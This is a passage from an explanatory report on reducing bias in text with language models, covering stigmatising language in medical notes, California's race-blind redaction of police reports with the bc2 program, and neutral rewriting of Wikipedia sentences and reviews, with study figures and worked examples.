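The software in the Edinburgh workshop learned to find such cases from descriptions that people had labelled. One version found 77% of the labelled stereotypes, and 93% of the descriptions it flagged as stereotypes had that label. But the labellers often disagreed with each other, so their labels were a rather uncertain standard. The participants wanted an archivist to check whatever the software flagged.

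A wrong note does less damage than a wrong rewrite, because the original words are still there and a reader can ignore the note. The same reasoning guided *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026), which labelled features such as language and repeated passages in 983,003 digitised books from Harvard Library and let users filter the text for themselves. Those labels describe the structure of the books, not offensive language, but a debiasing tool could work in the same way. It could show one reader a paragraph with the racist passages hidden and another the full text with notes.

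## Medical notes: rewriting language that blames or doubts patients

Doctors often rely on a colleague's notes to treat people they have never met, so a biased word in a medical record can affect someone's care within hours. A careless rewrite is also more dangerous here than in a news story, because the lost fact may be a symptom or a missed dose.

Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, searched 40,113 notes from a Chicago medical centre for 15 descriptors, such as "aggressive", "noncompliant" and "refuse". They trained a program to ignore irrelevant uses, such as "non-adherent bandage". After they adjusted for age, insurance, illness and other differences, the odds that a note contained a negative descriptor were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If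 5% of notes about white patients contained a negative descriptor, about 12% of notes about comparable Black patients would.

Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, looked for words that cast doubt on a patient's honesty or competence. These include "claims", "insists" and "poor historian", a medical term for someone who gives an unreliable account of their illness. Fewer than 1% of 13 million notes contained such language, but the odds of it appearing were 29% higher in notes about Black patients than in notes about white patients. Black patients also had 18% lower odds of being called a good or reliable historian. The pattern was reversed for Asian patients.

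Neither study shows that a particular word was unfair. Some patients do refuse treatment, and the researchers had only the notes as evidence. Sun and colleagues point out that "noncompliant" may reflect a barrier such as financial hardship. In that case the word records a real event but omits the reason for it, and deleting the word would remove the event from the record as well.

Sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain, shows how illness and race can combine. *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease* (Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues, 2026) used the same Chicago records, in which 99% of the patients with the disease were Black. Negative descriptors appeared in 15% of the notes about these patients, 7% of the notes about other Black patients, and 14% of the notes about people with opioid use disorder who did not have sickle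 cell disease. Wesevich and colleagues suspect that clinicians confuse needing opioids for pain with being addicted to them.

### The medical debiasing prompt

A team at Johns Hopkins University tested whether such language changes the treatment that a language model recommends, and whether a debiasing prompt helps. The prompt, which Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, print in full, tells the model to act as a physician and remove three kinds of stigmatising language:

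- Blame implies that patients are responsible for their condition, often by calling them irresponsible for not following advice.
- Doubt implies that a patient's account of symptoms or behaviour is untruthful, exaggerated or unreliable.
- Maligning portrays a patient as frustrating, difficult or socially undesirable. It also covers "unnecessary social, economic, or demographic details" that have no clinical relevance but may trigger a stereotype.

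The rules about facts are clearer than those in the crime news prompts. The model must keep every clinically relevant fact, add nothing, and remove language only if it is both stigmatising and clinically irrelevant. It must rephrase stigmatising language that carries relevant information. These rules give the model an order of priority, which Kuo and colleagues' prompts lack.

The hard part is deciding which details are clinically relevant. In the sickle cell note that Huang and colleagues used, the patient's girlfriend asks for a bus token to get home. The clinicians on the team left this out of their neutral version, and it does look like a gratuitous detail about poverty. But the same patient had missed an appointment after moving to a place where he has to push his wheelchair three blocks from the bus stop. A social worker might well want to know that the couple have trouble paying for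 transport.

A model could also cut "Black" from "a 48-year-old Black man with cirrhosis" as an unnecessary demographic detail. The clinicians' neutral version keeps the word, but it had to state the patient's race because the experiment varied it.

The prompt asks for the finished note and nothing else, so a doctor who receives it gets no list of changes.

### Two sentences from the sickle cell note

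The clinicians wrote a neutral and a stigmatising version of each note. The sickle cell patient comes to the emergency department with severe pain in his arms and legs. Two hours later, he "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" in the stigmatising version and "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral one.

"Insisting" and the quotation marks both suggest that the writer doesn't believe the patient, so both should go. The score has to stay, and so does "still", which shows the next doctor that the pain hasn't eased. "He remains in pain" would sound neutral but leave out how severe the pain is. The neutral version no longer attributes the score to the patient, but this does little harm because a pain score is normally the patient's own rating.

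In the second pair, the stigmatising version calls the man "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently". The neutral version says he has "about 8–10 pain crises per year" and typically needs opioids in the emergency department for them. No model could turn the first version into the second without inventing the number of crises, which appears nowhere in the stigmatising note.

A model that followed the prompt might write, "He is dependent on opioids and often comes to our emergency department." That removes some of the contempt, but "dependent" can still mean either that his body has adapted to a medicine he takes every day or that he is addicted. Changing it to "addicted to opioids" would turn the ambiguity into an accusation, while dropping the phrase could remove something a doctor needs to know before changing his dose.

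Even the clinicians' neutral version loses some facts. In the stigmatising note, the man "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early", while in the neutral one he "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed". The neutral version changes "frequently" to "sometimes" and omits that he runs out early, which matters to whoever writes his next prescription. "He often takes more oxycodone than prescribed and runs out early" would have kept both facts without the judgement in "overuses".

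### What happened when models rewrote the notes first

Huang and colleagues wrote notes for sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. They inserted up to 21 stigmatising phrases into each, seven of each kind. They also varied the patients' names, ages, genders and races, though every patient in the sickle cell notes was Black. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then chose a treatment from four options.

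For the sickle cell patient, the options ranged from ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller, to a 4 mg dose of hydromorphone, a strong opioid. The least intensive option scored 0, the two in the middle 50 and the most intensive 100. All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment when the notes contained stigmatising language. One stigmatising sentence was enough to shift the choices, and more shifted them further. Language that doubted the patient lowered the treatment scores most.

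The wording mattered far more than the patient's race, age or gender. Redacting only race would therefore have left most of the problem.

A lower score doesn't always mean worse care. The scale gives higher scores for more treatment, and the largest opioid dose is not obviously right for a man whom the second entry describes as asleep but easy to wake. Still, a doctor's tone shouldn't decide the dose. Huang and colleagues kept the vital signs and laboratory results identical in both versions and attribute the whole difference to tone. But some of it may come from information that only the neutral notes contain, such as the pain crises that the other version omits.

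Only one model per condition rewrote the stigmatising note with the debiasing prompt and then chose a treatment based on its own version. It was the model that the stigmatising language had skewed most, which was DeepSeek-V3.1 for sickle cell disease, Qwen-3.5 for obesity, Gemini 3 Flash for cirrhosis and Llama 4 for fibromyalgia. In a separate test, the models read the original note with their reasoning setting turned up, so that they worked through the case at length before choosing.

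Models that rewrote the note first still made skewed choices, and did worse than models that reasoned at length about the original. Reasoning reduced the skew but did not remove it, and helped much less when the note contained a lot of stigmatising language. Neither method improved the models' simulated attitudes much. Huang and colleagues measured these with a questionnaire for clinicians, which covers, for example, how much empathy they have for the patient and how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort.

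Each condition had a different model, so the results can't show whether the model or the illness caused a poor outcome. These models were also the worst performers, so a less susceptible model might do better with the same prompt.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't recognise the stigmatising language well enough to remove it, even though it influenced them. That is plausible, but two other explanations are possible. A model may have removed facts that supported stronger treatment along with the stigma. Or the neutral version may have contained facts missing from the stigmatising note, in which case even a perfect rewrite would have fallen short of the baseline.

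Measuring the fidelity of the rewrites would help distinguish between these explanations, but Huang and colleagues report no such measurement. Clinical experts helped refine the prompt, but that does not show whether the models' rewrites were faithful. In the news editors' results, chat models lost facts from most sentences, which is a good reason not to assume fidelity here. The team has published the models' raw outputs, so someone could still count the facts lost in the rewrites.

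A limit on output length can also cause losses. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* describes using GPT-3.5 to rewrite 63 psychiatric notes in empathetic, nonjudgmental language while strictly preserving the content. The researchers capped each output at 512 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 380 English words. Any rewrite that needed more space would lose its ending, however carefully the model had followed the prompt.

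### Detecting the language by prompting and by fine-tuning

If models rewrite badly because they don't recognise stigma, better detection should help. A hospital can describe the task in a prompt, or it can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples that people have labelled. Researchers usually compare the two with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

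Precision is the share of flagged passages that really are stigmatising, and recall is the share of stigmatising passages that the model flags. A model with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.8 has an F1 score of (2 × 0.6 × 0.8)/(0.6 + 0.8), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect.

Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, had clinicians label 1,015 short extracts from maternity and gynaecology notes as stigmatising, privileging (favourable to the patient) or neutral. With a plain prompt, the large model Llama 3.3 scored 0.34, averaged over the three labels. Naming the word to judge in the prompt raised the score to 0.78, and better instructions and examples raised it to 0.84. GatorTron, a fine-tuned medical model about 200 times smaller, scored 0.96.

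Huang and colleagues' debiasing prompt only defines three kinds of language, so the model has to find them in a whole note without being told which words to look at. Since naming the word led to a large gain, running a detector first and passing the flagged words to the rewriting model might work better, though Huang and colleagues did not try it.

Fine-tuning loses much of its advantage when the notes come from a different source. On hospital and emergency discharge summaries from Boston, GatorTron's score fell to 0.66, compared with 0.59 for Llama with the improved prompt. The same word can mean different things in different departments. "Difficult" is neutral in "a difficult extraction" during a birth but stigmatising in "a difficult historian".

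Context also explains much of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting in Sethi, Caskey and colleagues' *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (2026), which concerns addiction. On the full set of notes, a fine-tuned model scored 0.97 and a model prompted with guidelines scored 0.89. On notes that all contained a suspicious term, sometimes used harmlessly, as in a "junky" cough, the scores were 0.90 and 0.69.

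Prompting did better in another comparison. Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025), in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, gave a model 32 labelled examples in its prompt, and it scored 0.90. The best fine-tuned model scored 0.93 but needed 3,543 examples. The fine-tuned models' performance also varied more by patients' sex, age and race. For a hospital trying to reduce racial bias, this variation may matter more than the 0.03 difference in score.

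If a model mistakes a neutral description for judgemental language, its rewrite could soften the account of a serious complication. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) tested two small Llama models on 3,643 notes. The models classified 69% of emergency notes correctly but only 56% of plan-of-care notes, according to George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased?* (2026). They erred most often on long, dense notes, where they mistook neutral descriptions of complex illness for judgemental language.

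Word lists produce even more obvious false alarms. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 251 terms to compare notes drafted by AI from recorded consultations with the versions that clinicians signed. The share of note sections containing a listed term rose from 21.4% in the drafts to 24.0% after editing. But "control" alone made up about a third of the matches in the drafts, and "failure", which appears in diagnoses such as heart failure, was also common. Clinicians also added "apparently" 853 times, which is harder to excuse, so neutralising the draft doesn't guarantee a neutral final note.

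### When doubt is clinical information

Beach and colleagues think doctors should still be able to record doubt. A patient may misremember or lie, and a later doctor who doesn't know this could make a dangerous decision. They suggest replacing a general label with the specific problem. Instead of "poor historian", a doctor could write that the patient "is uncertain of some details". Other staff then know which part of the history to check, and the note doesn't discredit everything the patient says.

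Deciding what to do with ordinary attributions is harder. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* (Lee, Aysola and colleagues, 2024) counted "reports", "states" and "denies" as doubt language along with "claims". By this definition, 71% of 54,936 hospital admission notes contained doubt, and the odds were 21% higher for Black patients than for white patients. Beach and colleagues left ordinary attributions out of their count because doctors often use them without expressing doubt.

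Lee and colleagues offer "She took all her medications" as a more neutral version of "She reports taking all her medications". This removes the source and turns the patient's statement into the doctor's. In another of their examples, "Patient does not believe that hepatitis C is active" becomes "Patient does not have active hepatitis", which turns the patient's belief into a diagnosis that only a test could support. A model that learned from these pairs would remove doubting language by stating what patients report or believe as fact.

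Lee and colleagues have a point about unequal use. If doctors write "she has a headache" about white patients and "she says she has a headache" about Black patients, they treat the two groups differently, even though "says" is a neutral verb. A model that is given only one note can't correct this, but a hospital could adopt a single rule for all patients, such as attributing to the patient anything staff have not observed or confirmed.

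In the stigmatising version of Huang and colleagues' cirrhosis note, the patient "claims to have remained abstinent from alcohol" for 18 months, while the neutral version states the abstinence as a fact. The source can matter, because a team assessing him for a liver transplant would want to know whether anyone had confirmed the abstinence. "He reports 18 months without alcohol" removes the scornful tone but still makes clear that the information came from him.

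The same note describes the patient as "fatigued and irritable" and uncooperative with the neurological examination. The neutral version drops "irritable" and says that he "defers" the examination. Irritability sounds like a complaint about his character, but in someone with cirrhosis it can also be an early sign of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance that occurs when the liver fails to clear toxins from the blood. A debiasing prompt that treats every unflattering description as an insult could therefore remove a symptom from the note.

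Missed treatment is clinical information too. The cirrhosis patient is described as "intermittently noncompliant" with his diuretics, the drugs that should reduce the swelling in his legs, because of "trouble" getting to the pharmacy. A doctor who didn't know about the missed doses might conclude that the drugs had failed and prescribe more. A good rewrite would say that he has taken his diuretics only intermittently because he has difficulty getting to the pharmacy. Including the reason helps the doctor see a remedy, such as home delivery.

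Many notes don't record why a patient is not taking a medicine. Wesevich and colleagues advise clinicians to find out the reason, adjust the plan and record that instead of a negative label. A model can't find out the reason if all it has is a note that reads "noncompliant with hydroxyurea" (a drug for sickle cell disease). "Unable to get his hydroxyurea" would be kinder but might be false, since he may have stopped because of side effects. The most the model can safely write is "has not been taking hydroxyurea as prescribed; reason not recorded", so that the next doctor at least knows what to ask.

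## Police reports in California: hiding race and keeping the rest

A prosecutor deciding whether to charge someone with a crime rarely needs to know anyone's race, and since January 2025 California has required its prosecutors to make a first charging decision without it. They read police reports in which a person or a program has hidden race and, ideally, changed nothing else. This aim is narrower than that of a debiasing prompt, because an officer's stereotypes and loaded words stay in the text.

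### Two readings of each case

California's *AB 2778* (2022) divides the charging decision into two reviews. Before the first, the prosecutor's office must remove every "direct means of identifying the race" of suspects, victims and witnesses from the police reports and the suspect's criminal history. A prosecutor who doesn't know the redacted facts then decides whether to file charges, but not which ones. In the second review, the prosecutor reads the unredacted reports with all the other evidence and decides which charges to file, if any. If the second decision reverses the first, the office must record why.

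The same prosecutor carries out both reviews, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors* (2024). The redaction therefore hides information only temporarily.

The statute lists ten classes of cases that an office may leave out of the blind review, including homicides, domestic violence, sex crimes, gang crimes and hate crimes. One stated reason is the relevance of "racial animus" to the charging decision. Exclusion is optional, so hate crimes go through the blind review in any county whose office hasn't excluded them.

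An office also has to recognise a hate crime before excluding it. If an officer files a report as an ordinary assault and only one witness mentions a slur, the case may well reach the prosecutor with the slur hidden. Prompt 3 in the crime news study hid race in the same kind of story, but in California the slur is visible again at the second review.

### How bc2 redacts a report

Hiding race by hand in every case would be slow and expensive, so the state encouraged prosecutors' offices to use AI. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood built an open-source program for this, bc2, and describe it in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026). Prosecutors in 29 of California's 58 counties reported using it in early 2025, and offices used it to complete blind reviews of at least 119,030 cases that year.

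The program first turns the police report, which may be a scan with handwritten witness statements, into plain text. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then extracts the narrative, meaning the passages that describe events in full sentences. It leaves out the form fields that list details such as race, sex and address. The prompt for this step includes a threat to fine the model $1,000 if it returns no text, and another $2,000 if it misses the last narrative.

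Walia and colleagues tested this step on 3,140 records. It recovered the whole narrative in at least half of them, and at least 89.9% of the narrative in nine out of ten. The missing text was typically minor, such as a signature block.

GPT-4.1 then gets the narrative with a second prompt, which lists what to hide:

- race, ethnicity, nationality and language, including slurs
- names, nicknames and officers' ID numbers
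- hair colour, hairstyle, eye colour and skin colour
- places, from street addresses to shops, parks and neighbourhoods

The state only requires offices to hide explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, names, and skin colour. The developers chose to hide the other details because they expected them to reveal race.

The model replaces each detail that could reveal race with a placeholder in square brackets. A person's name becomes a role, such as "[Victim 1]", which stays the same throughout the case. People of the same race get the same number, so "a black woman" and "an African-American man" become "a [Race 1] woman" and "a [Race 1] man". The model has to use context, because "black" may describe a suspect or a jacket, and "Will" may be a name or a verb.

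In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) explain why an earlier version of the program already used labels instead of black bars. If every name were blacked out, a prosecutor reading about an assault might not be able to tell the victim from the suspect. They also left gender in the text because it can help show whether both people wanted the fight.

Like any debiasing prompt, the redaction prompt makes a language model write out the whole text again, but it forbids the model to change any character outside the bracketed placeholders. If a full stop is missing after a name, the model may add one only inside the placeholder. A program can check this rule more easily than an instruction to preserve the facts. bc2 compares the output with the original, allowing for the placeholders, and if more than 10% of the characters have changed, it rejects the output and tries again.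 This check would be useless for a free rewrite, in which the model may change any word.

The 10% limit is loose, though. A 250-word narrative has roughly 1,500 characters, so 150 of them could change. A model could drop the "not" from "the witness did not see a knife" and easily pass. Walia and colleagues found that a lower limit rejected good outputs over trivial changes, such as "a" becoming "an" before a placeholder. They counted the items that bc2 failed to hide, but they give no count of the words it altered or hid by mistake.

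The 2021 study checked 30 narratives for mistaken redactions. The earlier program, which used word patterns and lists of street names, found 97% of the items it should have hidden. Its precision was 93%, so about one redaction in 14 removed something that should have stayed.

Results from other kinds of text also favour placeholders. In *RedacBench* (2026), a test of redaction methods, GPT-4.1 scored 99.8 for faithfulness to the original when it only masked the sensitive items. When it used adversarial redaction, 3.36% of the statements in its output had no support in the original. A statement that replaced "Patti" with "Alice" would count as unsupported.

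Free rewriting also makes facts vaguer. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), models rewrote texts to hide people's identities. Details of occupation were among the facts lost most often, and the models tended to replace them with something more general. In a burglary report, changing "locksmith" to "tradesman" would remove the detail that explains how the man opened the door.

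### The Carver Street paragraph with placeholders

The invented news paragraph about the attack at Carver Street station makes the contrast clearer. A literal application of bc2's redaction prompt might give this:

> On another shameful Friday night in a city whose [Race 1] residents treat violence as a way of life, a 41-year-old [Race 2] man punched a [Race 1] bus driver outside [Station 1] and broke his jaw. Two passengers told police that the man shouted "Go back to [Location 1]". That morning he had shared an article headlined "[Race 1] Drivers Are Wrecking Our Buses". Prosecutors charged him with a hate crime and said he had picked the driver because the driver was [Race 1]. A [Race 1] Lives Matter march had passed the station an hour earlier.

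Only five of the 14 facts remain intact: the man's age, the driver's job, the broken jaw, the two passengers and the hate crime charge. Fact recall is 0.36, the same as for Prompt 3.

Yet the redacted version is more useful than Prompt 3's, which could describe a quarrel over a fare. In the redacted version, a man attacks someone of another race after sharing an article against that race, and prosecutors say he did it because of the victim's race. The reader doesn't know which race is which, but can still see why this might be a hate crime. Fact recall doesn't measure this difference because it gives no credit for a placeholder that preserves how the facts are related.

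The opening also keeps the stereotype that a racial group treats violence as a way of life, and the night is still described as "shameful". A prosecutor could notice the writer's contempt without knowing who it was aimed at.

The numbered placeholders can also reveal race, because a reader who can complete "[Race 1] Lives Matter" will know the race behind every "[Race 1]" in the text. A careful model would hide the movement's whole name, but the prompt has no instruction about movements.

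### What the program misses

Walia and colleagues tested the redaction on 1,067 police reports from around the United States, all with narratives of at least 250 words. GPT-5.5 searched the redacted narratives for missed items, and the team corrected its counts using 103 documents that a person had checked. The test is strict, because a single missed name in a 10,000-word narrative counts as a failure. The table gives the percentage of narratives with at least one item of each kind.

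| Item | Before redaction | First version of bc2 | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 97.8 | 11.1 | 2.1 |
| Explicit race or ethnicity | 25.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Physical description | 23.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Place | 97.8 | 21.6 | 3.8 |

Only a quarter of the narratives mentioned anyone's race explicitly, but nearly all contained names and places. A model told to delete racial words would therefore leave most of these reports unchanged, with many clues to race still in them.

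After redaction, 3.3% of the narratives still contained something that the state requires offices to hide, and 6.7% contained something from bc2's longer list, down from 30.0% with the first version. That version sometimes missed abbreviations such as B/M (Black male) and speech in foreign languages, so the developers added instructions for both. The largest gains were in hiding places and names, and the added instructions can't explain most of the improvement because explicit mentions of race were already rare. The developers found the errors in the same narratives they used for the final test, so bc2 may do somewhat worse on new reports.

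General privacy software did much worse. Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026, left at least one name in 66.6% of the narratives.

California offices reported incomplete redaction in 0.698% of the reports that bc2 processed. That figure is probably too low. It matches the counts in the appendix only if the total includes 93,091 cases from Los Angeles, whose office gave no breakdown of its failed reviews. Without Los Angeles, the rate is about 1.6%. Both rates include only the misses that prosecutors noticed and reported.

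The same offices abandoned 751 blind reviews, about 1% of the cases processed outside Los Angeles, because the redacted narratives were hard to read. More than half of them came from Monterey County. So a text can keep nearly all of its original words and still become too awkward to use.

### How well race can still be guessed

The redaction achieves little if a prosecutor can work out a suspect's race from the remaining clues. Walia and colleagues tested this on 1,445 reports that each had one arrested person and stated that person's race. They had xAI's Grok 4.3 rate each kind of clue in a narrative, such as names, neighbourhoods, clothing, cars and religion. Ratings near 0 indicated a white person, and ratings near 100 indicated someone who wasn't white. The team then used a statistical model to predict from the ratings whether the arrested person was white, and repeated the prediction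 without the ratings for clues that a redaction would hide.

They scored the predictions with the area under the curve (AUC). For two reports drawn from the same county, one about a white person and one about a non-white person, the AUC is the chance that the model rates the second as more likely to be about a non-white person. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1.

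| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| The full narrative | 0.821 |
| What remains after the redaction required by the state | 0.702 |
| What remains after bc2's redaction | 0.627 |
| Baseline, mainly the county's population and the alleged offence | 0.529 |

No redaction could sensibly go below the baseline, because prosecutors know their own county and have to know the offence. Walia and colleagues therefore compare each score with 0.529. After the state's redaction, the score is 0.702 − 0.529 = 0.173 above the baseline. bc2 lowers it by a further 0.702 − 0.627 = 0.075, and

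0.075 / 0.173 = 0.434

That is a 43.4% reduction in the clues that remain after the redaction the law requires. The published figure is 43.1%, presumably because it was calculated from unrounded scores. By the same arithmetic, the state's redaction removes about 41% of the removable clues in the full narrative, and bc2 removes about 66%, leaving about a third.

These scores assume perfect redaction, because the team left out ratings instead of having a model read the redacted narratives. The names that bc2 occasionally misses therefore don't count against it. The scores may also understate the effect of redaction, because Grok apparently rated the clues with the whole narrative in view. A name could have influenced its rating of a man's clothes or car, so some of the signal that seems to survive redaction may come from the name.

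People may be worse than software at guessing race from redacted reports. In the 2021 study, a researcher read redacted narratives from a large American county and judged whether a Black suspect was involved. The researcher's AUC was 0.65, compared with 0.75 for a program given the same narratives. This was little better than the 0.63 scored by a program given only the alleged offence. An experienced prosecutor might spot clues that the researcher missed.

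It is still unclear whether hiding race changes who gets charged. In the same study, prosecutors eventually charged 57% of cases with a blind review and 52% of the others, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for the type of case and other factors. That office's earlier charging decisions had shown little sign of racial bias, so the redaction probably had little to correct. Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?* describes a randomised trial with up to a dozen offices in Missouri, Washington and California. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended, but gave no results.

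Some public defenders object that redaction comes too late to correct for overpolicing. In *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025), Brendon Woods, the chief public defender of Alameda County, says the cases still come from overpoliced neighbourhoods, which are mostly Black and brown.

### Facts that go and clues that stay

Places are the largest group of facts that bc2 removes beyond the legal minimum. Chohlas-Wood told Poggio that names and locations are two of the biggest clues to race. But locations can also be evidence. When bc2 replaces "the 200 block of Richmond Street" with "the [Block 1] of [Street 1]", a prosecutor can't judge whether a suspect could have walked there from home in ten minutes. The prosecutor can still tell from the numbers whether two events happened on the same street.

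Appearance can matter even more. If a witness saw a blond robber and the police arrested a man with black hair, the mismatch may be the best evidence that they have the wrong man. The placeholders "[Hair Color 1]" and "[Hair Color 2]" would preserve the mismatch if the model numbers them correctly. Height and clothing stay in the text.

Walia and colleagues would keep a victim's words in African-American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, even though it may reveal the victim's race. They would do so because they think a prosecutor should decide on an unmodified set of facts. Suppose a woman tells an officer, "He be hitting me." In this dialect, "be" marks a habit, so she means that he hits her regularly. A model that changed the quotation to "He is hitting me" would turn repeated abuse into a single event.

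bc2 translates foreign-language quotations instead of masking them. For example, it replaces the Spanish for "two beers" with "[Translated: two beers]". The prosecutor has to trust the translation in the first review, and the label still reveals that someone was speaking another language.

### Can a rewrite remove one trait and leave the rest?

Placeholders work for names and addresses because a model can identify the specific words to replace. Dialect and tone run through a whole text, so removing them requires rewriting it. Two experiments tested how well such rewriting works, though neither concerned race.

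Barker and Kazakov (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in Text Classification via Prompt-Based Text Transformation*, tried to hide which country a reviewer came from. They trained a program on 10,000 reviews of Disneyland parks to guess the reviewer's country, and it was right for 50.5% of the original reviews. Deleting named people and places lowered its accuracy only to 47.5%, because ordinary words also indicated the reviewer's country. For example, British reviewers wrote "queue" and "staff" far more often than Americans did.

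Barker and Kazakov then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the reviews under four different prompts. The most effective one asked for "globally neutral English without idioms or slang" and no cues to nationality. It reduced the program's accuracy to 32.9%, not far above the 25% it would have scored by always naming one of the two most common countries. A prompt that made every reviewer sound English worked nearly as well, at 35.6%, because it made the reviewers sound alike.

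To check that the meaning had survived, they trained a program to predict each review's star rating. It was right for 56.3% of the originals and 56.6% of the neutral versions, so they conclude that the core meaning was intact. But a star rating reflects very little of a review's content. "A ride broke down with my son on it" and "We were disappointed" might both earn two stars. The prompts also limited each rewrite to 50 tokens, fewer than 40 words, while the originals could have up to 100 words. The rewrites must have lost many details, which nobody counted.

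Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, set GPT-4 the harder task of removing the writer's opinion from 2,000 Amazon reviews while keeping all other information. In the most successful method, the model first listed the passages that revealed an opinion and then rewrote the review without them. A program that correctly classified 88.5% of the original reviews as good or bad still classified about 75.7% of the rewrites correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. It could also identify the type of product as accurately as before.

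Three people who did the same task by hand on 152 reviews did no better, with 80.0% still detectable. The difficulty therefore lies partly in the texts.

In one example, a customer complained that a security program "slowed my computer" and wanted to return it. GPT-4 listed the slowdown as an opinion and replaced it with "changes in my computer's performance", although the slowdown is a fact that anyone could test. It kept the customer's plan to return the product, which still reveals the opinion that the rewrite was meant to hide.

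Racial clues in a police report can be hard to separate from the evidence. If a victim says that the attacker followed her home from her mosque, the word "mosque" suggests something about her background and also establishes where the attacker first saw her. Replacing it with either "[Location 1]" or "a building" hides the clue, but only "[Location 1]" shows the prosecutor that something has been removed.

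Telling a model to ignore race, instead of hiding it, can lead the model to ignore what the person reports as well. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, found that models asked how far to trust a stranger's report often gave it no weight. Where the gap was widest, this happened 46% of the time for a stranger described as Black and 9% for one described as white. When the researchers told a small OpenAI model to treat the description as irrelevant, it disregarded 63% to 93% of the reports from every group, including people with no description.

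## Wikipedia edits and partisan headlines: who finds a neutral rewrite better

Two studies, one of Wikipedia sentences and one of partisan headlines, tested instructions much like the debiasing prompts for crime news, though neither was about race. In both, ordinary readers gave their opinions of the rewrites.

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a version of GPT-4 from January 2024 correct 200 sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged for breaking the site's neutrality policy. The sentences come from real revisions between 2004 and 2019, so each has an editor's correction for comparison. The prompt required minimal changes. The model had to attribute opinions to the people who hold them and avoid judgemental language, wording that hints at how believable a claim is, and stereotypes about gender, race or other groups.

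GPT-4 rewrote each sentence either directly or after critiquing the sentence's bias. The team ran both methods with and without a reminder to change as few words as possible, which gave 800 rewrites.

### Recall and precision of edits

Ashkinaze and colleagues used recall and precision, the measures for detecting stigmatising language in medical notes, to compare the words that GPT-4 removed with those that the editor removed:

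recall = words both removed / words the editor removed

precision = words both removed / words the model removed

Take an invented sentence:

> The heroic sheriff finally drove the lazy, thieving Mexican railway workers from their camp in 1903.

An editor cuts "heroic", "finally", "lazy" and "thieving". A model returns this instead:

> Authorities finally relocated railway employees from the area in 1903.

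The model removed eight words, not counting small ones such as "the": "heroic", "sheriff", "drove", "lazy", "thieving", "Mexican", "workers" and "camp". Three of them are among the four the editor removed, so recall is 3/4, or 0.75, and precision is 3/8, or about 0.38. GPT-4's averages were close, at 0.79 for recall and 0.37 for precision.

Precision doesn't measure how much harm the extra changes did, because it counts every changed word equally. Replacing "workers" with "employees" does little harm, but removing "drove", "Mexican" and "camp" means the reader no longer learns that a sheriff forced Mexican workers out of the place where they lived. Neither measure counts the words that a model adds.

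The table gives the average number of words added and removed per sentence, again without small words.

| Who rewrote the sentence | Added | Removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors | 1.4 | 2.4 | – | – |
| GPT-4, critique first | 17.5 | 8.4 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, critique first, with reminder | 6.8 | 6.1 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4, direct | 5.1 | 5.4 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
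| GPT-4, direct, with reminder | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

Across the four methods, GPT-4 added an average of 8.0 words per sentence and removed 5.8, while the editors mostly removed words. Nearly all of the net increase came from the rewrites that began with a critique. When GPT-4 rewrote sentences directly, it removed slightly more words than it added. A critique is a paragraph of complaints, and the model may have added words to address each one.

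With direct rewriting, reminding GPT-4 to change little raised its precision from 0.37 to 0.47 but lowered its recall from 0.77 to 0.67, so it left in a third of the words that the editors cut. Even with the reminder, it changed about six words per sentence, compared with the editors' four.

Later Wikipedia prompts try to limit the extra changes in other ways. One in *TSM-Bench* (2026), a test for programs that detect AI-written text, asks for as few changes as possible and sets a maximum number of words. The word limit should prevent long additions, although a model can also meet it by dropping facts. A prompt from Sun and colleagues forbids new facts, sources and viewpoints. If the model can't apply any of the policy without outside information, it has to return the sentence unchanged, an option that the crime news prompts lack.

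### What the extra words did

Ashkinaze and colleagues had two team members check 48 of the rewrites for needless additions and removals. They found additions in 14 and removals in 3, but no invented facts. Most of the additions were hedges or attempts to present both sides. In a sentence about which operating systems supported a feature, for example, GPT-4 advised readers to check the documentation.

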